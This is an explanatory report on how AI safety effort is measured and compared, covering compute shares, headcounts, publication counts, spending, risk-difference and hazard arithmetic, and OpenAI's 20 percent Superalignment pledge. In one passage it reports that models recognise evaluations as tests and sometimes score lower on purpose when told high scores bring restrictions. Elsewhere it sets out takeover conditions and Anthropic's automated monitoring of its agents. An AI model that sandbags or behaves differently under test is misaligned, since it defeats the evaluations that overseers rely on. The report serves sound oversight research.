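# Quantifying AI safety effort and comparing low-effort with high-effort AI development

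## What does it mean to compare low and high safety effort?

AI safety effort is the people, money, computing power and time that a developer, or the whole field, devotes to making AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. Comparing low and high effort means asking how likely a catastrophe would be if advanced AI were built with very little of this effort or with a lot, and how much the two probabilities differ. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no accident data, and almost every risk figure is someone's judgement or a calculation that starts from one.

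### Developers, alignment and AI takeover

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a model adaptable to many tasks) with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A "large" frontier developer also has annual gross revenue above $500 million. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of the companies the law covers.

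AI developers' main input is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic analysis of proposals to slow AI development, divides a developer's compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research (making AI systems more able), and safety research (making them less likely to do harm). Compute used for one is not available for the others.

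Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult because developers train models on examples and cannot fully predict what a model will learn from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because the training examples had not distinguished getting the coin from going to that spot. Safety research also includes interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing, and some lists are much longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes secure facilities for evaluation, the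 analysis of effects on society, and methods for verifying that a finished system works as specified.

The catastrophe considered here is AI takeover, an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems are able to undermine human control, they have a propensity to do so, and their deployment gives them the opportunity. Safety effort can target any of these conditions. Alignment research tries to reduce the propensity, monitoring and restricted permissions limit the opportunity, and deciding not to train a stronger model limits the ability.

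Experts disagree about whether any of this will be needed. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. On the second view, extra effort to prevent takeover achieves almost nothing, because there is almost no risk to remove. The legal threshold for catastrophic risk is also far lower than takeover. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, so a company can do a lot of work on what the law calls catastrophic risk while hardly addressing takeover.

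### Inputs, work and outcome

"Safety effort" can mean inputs, work done or outcomes, and these need to be separated. Inputs include researchers, dollars and chips. Work done includes the experiments those researchers run, the tests they carry out and the faults they fix. The outcome is a lower probability of catastrophe. People care most about the outcome, but inputs are the easiest to count, so people usually measure safety effort with a countable proxy such as headcount. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have the government set minimum compute shares for safety, but it calls such rules "imperfect proxies" for the real goal of lowering risk.

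In the work Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog, researchers audit a new model several times during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they quickly look for a rough cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again using what they have learned. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why the problem looks intractable.

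The same amount of money and chips can produce different amounts of safety work. One team may spend its budget on audits that find faults, while another builds a tool that nobody adopts. The label "safety research" is also unreliable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and expects regulators to have trouble telling the two apart because companies know far more about the research than regulators do. Some of what a developer counts as safety research will therefore also advance capabilities, an effect called capability spillover.

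The link between work and outcome is weaker still. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models score lower on capability tests after being told that a high score would bring restrictions. An audit can therefore find no problems because the model behaved differently under test. More audits of the same type would then add to the recorded work without reducing the risk, and could raise it if the clean results persuade the company to release the model. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence on how well current risk management practices perform in the real world, and Gan observes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of risk removed. Figures for spending or staff are evidence of effort, but a separate argument is needed to show how much that effort improves safety.

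### Time and the readiness to stop

The useful unit for comparing low and high safety effort is an effort regime, a whole pattern of development that consists of the share of compute spent on safety, the time allowed and the readiness to stop when warning signs appear. Suppose, for example, that two developers spend the same share of their compute on safety, but one takes eighteen months to make the same progress that the other makes in three years. The slower developer has twice as long to find problems before the strongest models arrive. If both use the same amount of compute each month, the slower one also does twice as much safety work in total.

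*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible regimes by political will and the time for safety work that it would provide. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time, the margin over the nearest rival that a developer or country could use for safety. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small internal team has limited compute and little institutional support. The time available in Plan A is up to sixty times that in Plan C, whereas a company that raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 percent to 100 percent would multiply its monthly effort by only twenty.

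A developer can also have plenty of time for safety research but give it no compute. This would happen under the simplest option in the AI Futures Project's proposals, a temporary pause in which companies devote all their compute to serving customers. Taking more time also carries risks, because a dangerous model that stays in operation for longer has more chances to do damage, and a developer that waits may be overtaken by a less careful one.

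A good part of the value of testing depends on the developer's readiness to stop, which does not appear in any budget. Suppose two developers run the same audit at the same cost and find the same fault. If one of them will release the model on the planned date whatever the audit finds, its audit has done little to make that release safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), an analysis of a hypothetical US government programme, makes it a separate priority for the project to stay able to turn away from rapid development if the evidence suggests that the project cannot proceed safely. The AI Futures Project adds that companies may need to write contingency plans in advance, for instance for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and may need internal rules strong enough that outsiders can trust them to follow those plans.

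### Shares and amounts

A safety share is safety effort as a fraction of a stated total, so it depends on which total is used. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the paper on deadlines, assumes a developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety then has 5 percent of all compute and about 9 percent of research compute. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the totals could think they describe two different companies.

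If a developer uses a constant share of its compute for safety, the amount grows as its total compute grows. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a steady 5 percent share is twice as much compute after half a year and eight times as much after eighteen months. The amount can rise even while the share falls. If total compute grows from 100 units to 800 while safety compute grows from 5 units to 20, a critic can accurately say that the company has halved its commitment to safety, even though the company can just as accurately reply that it has quadrupled it.

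Whether the amount of safety work or its share of the total is the better measure depends on what safety research is like. If the unsolved problems form a fixed list, the amount of work determines how soon researchers finish it. But if every gain in capability brings new problems, safety research has to keep pace with capability research, and the share is the better guide. Gan assumes the latter in a model where the growth of safety knowledge depends on the share of compute, not the amount. A different assumption would change what a constant share achieves.

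The effect of giving safety a larger share of compute also depends on where that compute comes from. If the developer takes it from serving customers, capabilities advance on the same schedule as before. If the developer takes it from capability research, capability progress slows too, so two parts of the effort regime change at once.

### The risk difference

The risk difference is the probability of catastrophe under low effort minus the probability under high effort:

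risk difference = P(low effort) − P(high effort)

The comparison is counterfactual, between two ways the same world could develop AI, at most one of which will happen. Both versions start with the same capabilities, the same rivals behind the leading developer and an equally difficult alignment problem. They differ in safety effort and its consequences, including a rival's decision to overtake a developer that has slowed down. Bengio and colleagues similarly define "marginal risk" as the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing technology already poses.

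Comparing two real companies does not isolate the effect of safety effort. One company may be safe without any effort because its models are weak, while another may be spending heavily on safety because it finds its own models alarming. The comparison would then make safety effort look harmful.

The two versions also need to be compared at the same endpoint. If the count stops at the end of a given year, dangers that the slow programme has only postponed are counted as avoided. Gan avoids this by following every policy to the same level of capability and comparing it with a single full-speed path. The comparison also needs to specify whose effort changes. If one of three frontier developers doubles its safety work, the other two can still cause the catastrophe, so the risk difference for one company's decision may be much smaller than for a rule that binds all three.

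Published comparisons may reflect more than a difference in safety spending. For example, the AI Futures Project gives an illustrative 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed and about 40 percent under strict risk limits. The gap of roughly 35 points reflects a change in the whole development regime, so it can't be attributed to safety spending alone.

The risk ratio is the risk under high effort divided by the risk under low effort. Suppose low effort carries a 90 percent risk in one hypothetical world and a 20 percent risk in another, and high effort halves the risk in each. The ratio is 0.5 in both worlds, but the difference between the two risks is 45 percentage points in the first world and 10 in the second. The difference is the figure to use when deciding what a precaution is worth, because it gives the probability that the precaution averts the catastrophe. It can never exceed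 the risk under low effort, so a person who puts the risk of takeover at 1 percent and a person who puts it at 90 percent can agree entirely about how well safety research works and still disagree about how much to give up for it.

### Cumulative hazard

Probabilities are awkward to add up over time, because a catastrophe in March can only happen if none happened in February. Formal models therefore work with a hazard rate: the monthly chance of catastrophe in a world that has so far escaped it. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* uses "hazard" for any event or activity that could cause harm, which is a different idea.) The sum of the monthly hazards over a period is the cumulative hazard, H. It is tied to the probability P of a catastrophe in that period by

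P = 1 − e^(−H), or equivalently H = −ln(1 − P).

The logarithm is there because the chance of surviving a year is the product of the chances of surviving each month, and logarithms turn products into sums. In Gan's worked example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability P of about 11 percent. H and P are nearly equal when they are small, but they diverge as H grows because P cannot exceed 1 and H has no upper limit.

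For that reason equal cuts in hazard give unequal cuts in probability. The two invented worlds show it:

| Risk under low effort | Cumulative hazard | Risk after subtracting 0.2 from H | Risk after halving H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 87.8% (down 2.2 points) | 68.4% (down 21.6 points) |
| 20% | 0.22 | 2.3% (down 17.7 points) | 10.6% (down 9.4 points) |

Subtracting 0.2 from the hazard is like removing one danger of fixed size. In the safer world, that danger was nearly the whole problem. In the dangerous world, many others remain, and one of them usually causes the catastrophe anyway. Halving the hazard is like making every danger half as likely at each moment, which lowers the risk more in the dangerous world. But the benefit doesn't keep growing with the starting risk. It is largest when the starting risk is 75 percent, where halving the hazard removes 25 percentage points, and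 falls to only 9 points when the starting risk is 99 percent.

In Gan's models, safety knowledge reduces all later hazard proportionally. One policy in the allocation paper lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent if the assumed full-speed risk is 75 percent, and to 14 percent if it is 25 percent. The reduction in percentage points is more than twice as large in the more dangerous case, but the policy removes almost the same fraction of the cumulative hazard in both cases, a little under half.

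## How is safety effort counted, and what do the counts show?

Estimating what safety effort achieves requires a measure of the effort itself, which can be based on people, publications, money or compute. The most detailed recent figures come from one company, Anthropic. In September 2026 it published the share of its research compute that went to safety in one week of July, and in October it filed a share prospectus that describes its spending on compute. Together, the two disclosures suggest that safety research uses about 4 percent of the company's compute. This estimate is rough, and the same work can come out as 2 percent or 60 percent depending on which total it is divided by.

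### People

Headcounts usually use full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. Whoever does the counting must decide which jobs qualify. A researcher who studies whether models deceive their testers clearly qualifies. Harder cases include a security engineer who guards a model against theft and a product engineer who spends a month making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Counting only the people on safety teams understates the total by leaving out safety work on other teams, but also overstates it by including the full week of a safety researcher whose results mainly improve the product.

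Another weakness of counting the whole field is that a researcher inside a frontier developer, who can experiment on unreleased models with a large supply of chips, counts the same as a student with one rented machine.

Safety's share of a company's staff can be much larger than its share of the compute. Some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, as Anthropic pointed out when it released its compute figures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A little algebra shows how far apart the two shares can be. Let h be the fraction of research staff who work on safety, and r the compute that a safety researcher uses relative to a capability researcher. Then

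safety's share of research compute = hr / (hr + 1 − h).

Suppose safety research uses 6 percent of a company's compute. If safety researchers each use as much compute as other researchers, 6 percent of the staff work on safety. If they use a third as much, 16 percent do, and if they use a tenth as much, 39 percent do. These ratios are invented, but three companies with very different shares of staff working on safety could truthfully publish the same compute figure.

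Headcounts are also becoming less informative because AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure is Anthropic's rating of itself, based on Slack messages and other internal records. If it is roughly right, headcounts cover a shrinking share of the work.

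Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) is an example of safety work that involves few people. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. Of more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system read transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those cases a week reached a human. A headcount would include the people who read the 50 cases and the engineers who built the monitors, but not the checking that software does. Adding the agents to the headcount wouldn't fix this, because they do all kinds of research and engineering, and counting the safety portion would first require a rate for converting agents into researchers.

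### Publications

Outsiders can count publications without the company's help. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected the title and date of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023. Finke gave each title to Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, and asked it for the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time.

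The curves did not match the companies' reputations. People in Finke's social circle generally believed that Anthropic devoted the most resources to making AI go well, with OpenAI and DeepMind tied behind it. But Anthropic's share of safety publications was trending strongly downward, while OpenAI's was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly. Finke suggests that someone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

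The samples are too small to support a ranking of the companies. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year. If three of those six were about safety, a conventional 90 percent confidence interval would extend about 34 percentage points either side of 50 percent. Finke's regression narrows the uncertainty by also using data from neighbouring years, which assumes that the safety share changes smoothly. The companies' intervals still overlap or nearly overlap.

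Classifying papers by title adds error, and rounding adds more. If the language model gives each of ten papers a 40 percent chance of being safety work, the expected number of safety papers is four, but the method counts none. At 60 percent each, it counts all ten when the expected number is six. Rounding could therefore bias the count in either direction, depending on how many titles are ambiguous and whether their probabilities fall above or below 50 percent.

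Finke's own main concern about the count is that it gives equal weight to a post on the front page of a company's website and an entry in a paper index, which represent different amounts of work. OpenAI also seems to have a higher bar for publishing posts than Anthropic. Finke thinks DeepMind's share is the closest of the three to the real division of researchers' time, because its index is not limited to what the company chooses to feature on a blog.

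Commenters on the forum version of Finke's study pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment blog, which the study did not cover. This omission bears on the study's most surprising result, because it makes Anthropic's share too low and could create a false downward trend if the company moved more of its safety writing to that blog. Finke accepted that the study needed a second version, and had already suggested another explanation, that Anthropic may do as much safety research as before while the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, publish more.

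Secrecy has the opposite effect, and probably a larger one. Another commenter argued that frontier developers publish little of the research that makes their language models more capable, so public counts omit much of the work that safety should be compared with. Suppose a company produces 20 safety results and 80 capability results, and publishes 15 of the safety results and 10 of the capability results. Safety makes up 20 percent of its research but 60 percent of its publications. Finke replied that successful capability results ought to become public after about six months, but the commenter answered that frontier developers rarely share them at all. The commenter also noted that DeepMind freely publishes scientific work unrelated to its Gemini language models, which lowers its apparent safety share relative to companies with no such work to publish.

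Published shares are therefore likely to exaggerate how much of frontier research goes to safety. Changes in publishing habits can also distort the trend, because a company that becomes more secretive about capabilities will appear to care more about safety. Finke proposes counting preprints (papers posted before peer review) and weighting them by the number of authors. This would bring the measure closer to a headcount but would still miss unpublished capability research.

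### Money

Company accounts are audited and cover everything the company pays for, but they do not separate out safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, lists three main costs: serving customers, research and development (which includes safety research), and sales and marketing. Gan quotes the company as planning and assessing its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so a separate figure for safety may not exist even in its own financial records.

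The accounts give a good idea of the totals. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which describes a draft of the prospectus. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware divided compute for the first half of 2026 into the uses below. The figures for free access and research are the outlet's estimates.

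| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic reported that safety took 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July. If safety took the same share of the last line in 2026, the company spent about $356 million on safety compute in six months. This estimate combines mismatched sources, so it gives only an order of magnitude. It also leaves out salaries, which matter more for safety than for other research if safety work needs less compute.

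Spending figures also omit the money a company loses by being careful, and in this respect they understate its effort. Gan notes that Anthropic says it has delayed releases and initially limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. A month's delay can cost a large developer more in sales than it spends on safety researchers in a year, but its accounts don't record the lost sales.

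Spending is also an unreliable measure of how much work is done, because prices and efficiency vary. Anthropic pays more per unit for compute bought at short notice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than large training runs do, because the chips sit idle between runs and during debugging. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer calculations than a dollar spent on final training, so safety research that consists mostly of small experiments would account for a larger share of spending than of calculations.

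Denain and Wu also show what it takes to estimate one category of research spending from outside. They wanted to know how much of a developer's research budget goes to final training runs, the ones that produce the models it releases. They took the number of calculations in each run, divided it by the number that a chip completes in an hour at a realistic level of efficiency, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price:

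cost = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second × efficiency × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

For the main stage of training, they assumed an efficiency between 15 and 35 percent and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. At the extremes of both ranges, the estimated cost of the same training run could differ by a factor of almost five. Their central estimates for the share of research compute spending that went to final training runs were 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024 and, in later periods, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The Z.ai figure may also be off because the company's reported spending leaves out hardware it owns.

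Safety research would be harder to estimate this way. The number of calculations in a final training run can often be estimated from the released model's size and training data, but a safety experiment may leave no public record.

Ratios of capability spending to safety spending have all these problems, and the choice of what to compare can matter more than any of them. The rest of Anthropic's research and internal compute was about 16 times the estimated $356 million in safety compute for the same half year. All the company's other compute, including what serves customers, was 24 times that estimate. Tom's Hardware also adds up the deals Anthropic has signed for future computing capacity, some of which run to 2036, and arrives at roughly $800 billion. Comparing that total with six months of safety compute would give a ratio of more than 2,000 to 1, even with every figure quoted correctly.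 A ratio means little unless both sides cover the same organisations and the same period, and unless the larger side excludes compute that serves customers when the claim is about research.

### Compute

Counting compute avoids some of these problems because a developer can measure chip time directly, in the same unit for every use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most specific figure available. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development went to safety work. This category included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

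Anthropic calls the figure conservative. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. This rule lowers the safety share more when there is more mixed research. Suppose that out of every 100 units of research compute, 6 go to pure safety work and 10 to projects that serve both ends equally. Anthropic's rule gives safety 6 percent, and splitting the mixed projects evenly gives 11 percent. A company that wanted to look careful could count them all as safety and report 16 percent. Anthropic has not published the size of its mixed category, so the true figure could be close to 6 percent or well above it.

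A count made for regulation would probably be stricter still. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, draft a definition for rules that would limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. They want the definition to work even if companies relabel projects to escape the limit, and they would rather class harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for slowing AI down, but they would make a count of safety effort too low and leave out safety research that relies mainly on people.

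One week is a short sample for a company whose workload changes with its release schedule. If Anthropic used 100 units of research compute in an ordinary week, with 6 for safety, a large training run that added 50 units would lower the safety share to 4 percent without any cut to safety work. If pre-release testing instead added 6 units of safety compute to that ordinary week, the share would rise to more than 11 percent. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a year of weekly figures would show whether July was typical. Gan adds that the week's figure relies on best-effort labels, so some of the compute may be in the wrong category.

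In the research that AI carried out, safety's share was about 12 percent, twice the overall figure. If AI-led research used a quarter of all research compute, safety's share of the remainder would have been 4 percent, because 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6. The quarter is an assumption, since the shares that Anthropic reports for AI-led work describe work done, not compute. The difference may arise because the remainder includes the largest training runs, which use a great deal of compute and count as capability research. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that AI agents favour safety projects or that the company has prioritised safety in the work it automates.

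Some safety compute may fall outside research. The automatic monitors that check Anthropic's agents use compute, as do classifiers, which screen customers' requests for dangerous content. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a format for public disclosure that lists classifiers separately. The hypothetical company in its example uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and 19 percent for serving customers, with 7 percent idle. Counting only research would put this company's safety effort at no more than 4 percent of its compute, and including the classifiers would raise that limit to 8 percent. The classifiers mostly guard against misuse by people, so the lower figure is a better guide to effort against AI takeover.

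Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify the disclosures. In the full version of the proposal, they describe a log in which a company records each workload's chip-hours, type, user, kind of chip, model and data. The company converts different chips to a common unit, classifies each workload as capability research or something else, and publishes the totals. They concede that a company under pressure to cheat could defeat a simple version of the log, but argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error is small enough to check capability research's 64 percent share, but larger than the entire 4 percent category that includes safety research. Auditors could then confirm that a company had slowed its capability research much more easily than they could confirm that it had doubled its safety research.

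Anthropic's 6 percent has had no such audit. The company says it will give independent evaluators access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams' so they can monitor measurements like this one. Until they report, the figure is only self-reported, although the rule for mixed work biases it downward. It could still be too high as a measure of work on takeover, since evaluations may also test for misuse by people.

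### How the denominator changes the picture

To get from a share of research compute to a share of all compute, multiply by the fraction of compute that goes to research. Tom's Hardware puts training, research and internal use at 66 percent or more of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, which gives

0.06 × 0.66 ≈ 0.04, or about 4 percent of all compute.

This is an illustration, because the two inputs do not match. The 6 percent measures compute over one week in July, while the 66 percent measures dollars over the previous six months. The categories also differ, since internal use may include Claude's work for staff who do no research. If there is a lot of that work, safety's share of all compute is below 4 percent. But the 66 percent is a minimum. If everything except serving paying customers counted as research, it would be 73 percent and the result would be 4.4 percent.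 Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the 6 percent.

The next table divides the same estimated $356 million of safety compute by five totals. The first row uses Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs accounted for roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The fourth assumes that compute made up 58 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses, as it did in 2025.

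| Denominator, first half of 2026 | Size | Safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.59 billion | 60% |
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6% |
| All compute | $8.95 billion | 4.0% |
| All operating expenses | $15.4 billion | 2.3% |
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |

A company could use the first row to claim that it spends more than half as much on safety compute as on training its models. This would be accurate if "training" meant only final training runs, but most readers would take it to mean the whole cost of developing a model, which is about ten times as large. The share of operating expenses, by contrast, understates safety effort because it compares only safety compute with a total that includes all staff salaries.

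The denominator also affects the apparent trend. Suppose, for comparison, that safety also took 6 percent of Anthropic's research and internal compute in the first half of 2025. Safety compute would then have grown nearly fivefold, from about $72 million to $356 million, while its share of research and internal compute stayed at 6 percent. Its share of all compute would have risen from 3.1 to 4.0 percent, because research and internal compute grew faster than compute for serving customers. As a share of revenue, it would have fallen from 6.2 to 2.2 percent, because revenue grew fourteenfold.

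A policy's effect can look larger or smaller for the same reason. In Larsen and Dean's example, a rule that limits capability research moves much of its compute to customers and some to other work. Research outside capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent of all compute, a bit less than threefold. Its share of research compute rises from 6 to 37 percent, more than sixfold, because capability research also shrinks from 64 to 19 percent of all compute. Only the first comparison shows how much more compute the researchers have.

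Comparisons between companies also need to count the same compute at each one. Some developers rent most of their compute and others belong to companies with large data centres, so the chips a company owns can be a poor guide to what its AI developers use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that five large developers use for AI research and for running their models, whoever owns the chips. This total is a better denominator, but it still combines research with serving customers. A developer with few customers might use 90 percent of its compute for research, and a popular one 30 percent. If each gives safety 6 percent of its research compute, safety gets 5.4 percent of all compute at the first and 1.8 percent at the second. This threefold difference comes entirely from how much compute each uses to serve customers, so safety's share of research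 compute is a fairer measure for comparing research priorities.

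## What have pledged shares of compute and budget amounted to?

The best-known pledge in AI safety is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to spend 20 percent of its compute on aligning superintelligent AI, counting only the compute it had already secured. Ten months later, people familiar with the work told a reporter that the team responsible had never received anything close to that amount. Later proposals would set a higher share, write it into law, or name a sum in dollars, and each makes some things easier to check than others.

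### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team, called Superalignment, four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute. That helps explain why OpenAI pledged compute rather than staff. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Work on the safety of existing models such as ChatGPT was separate. Superalignment was the company's main effort on the problem, but OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute, so not all of the 20 percent had to go to Superalignment.

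Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. But "secured to date" fixes the base on the day of the announcement, so compute that OpenAI acquired later added nothing to what it owed. If total compute has doubled n times since then, the promised compute as a share of the current total is

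20% ÷ 2ⁿ.

After two doublings, 20 percent of the original stock of compute is only 5 percent of the current stock. That would take a year if compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. Readers could easily miss this. The South China Morning Post described the promise as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of everything the company would have until 2027.

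The rate of delivery was unclear too. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Kahn quotes a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. The table compares these readings for a hypothetical company that uses 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles that amount every year.

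| Reading of the promise | Share of compute in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 |
| 20% of the original compute, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
| 5% of the original compute, every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 1% of the original for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 20 |

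Safety work would get fifteen times as much compute under the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge as under the least generous. OpenAI didn't state in the announcement how much compute it had secured, so outsiders could not convert even the clearest reading into a number of chips.

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike then wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

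Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that teams at OpenAI could get compute in two ways. The company set regular budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between those reviews. The team's regular budget was far below the promised level, and managers routinely rejected its flex requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

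This is fairly good evidence that the team was short of compute, but it does not establish by how much. All six sources agreed that the team got nowhere near 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023, and Leike's public complaint fits their account. The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, while one said it had existed from the beginning. The sources were anonymous, OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and nobody published the team's actual budget.

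Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then depends on how the promise is read. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, the company had until July 2027 to deliver it and could still have given it to other teams. But the people it had hired to use the compute were no longer working together.

On 1 August 2024, Altman restated the commitment in a post quoted by Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. He said the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023, but the new version covered safety work of any kind instead of superintelligence alignment, replaced compute "secured to date" with "the computing resources", without a date, and dropped the four-year period. Windows Central reported the commitment as "up to 20%",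 which turns a minimum into a maximum. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* noted that the restatement followed Leike's claim that OpenAI had not kept its word.

If "the computing resources" meant all current compute, the new pledge was for more compute than the 2023 pledge, but its broader definition of safety made it easier to reach. For example, a company might already use 12 percent of its compute to make its current products safe and 1 percent to study the alignment of superintelligence. It would need another 19 percentage points to meet a 20 percent pledge for superintelligence alignment alone, but only 7 to meet a 20 percent pledge for all safety work, and it could use all 7 for its current products.

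OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for how much of either version it has delivered. In August 2026, it introduced a system to monitor its riskiest AI work, which adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, and that the extra compute varies a lot with the workload. If the monitored work takes 30 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring adds 6 units and makes up 5.7 percent of the new total. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the share would be 20 ÷ 120, or 16.7 percent. Monitoring would clearly count towards Altman's company-wide version of the pledge, but it would count towards the original only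 if it put superintelligence alignment research into practice.

### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This much-cited call for a larger share is a request to others, so it isn't binding.

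Their category is much wider than alignment. It includes problems that need breakthroughs before AI can be reliably safe: overseeing systems that may produce false but convincing answers, making them behave predictably in new situations, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias and representing the values of different populations, and preparing for failures so far seen only in theory or the laboratory. It also includes work that supports governance and limits the damage if other measures fail, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, assessments of risk to society, and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, influence operations and biological threats.

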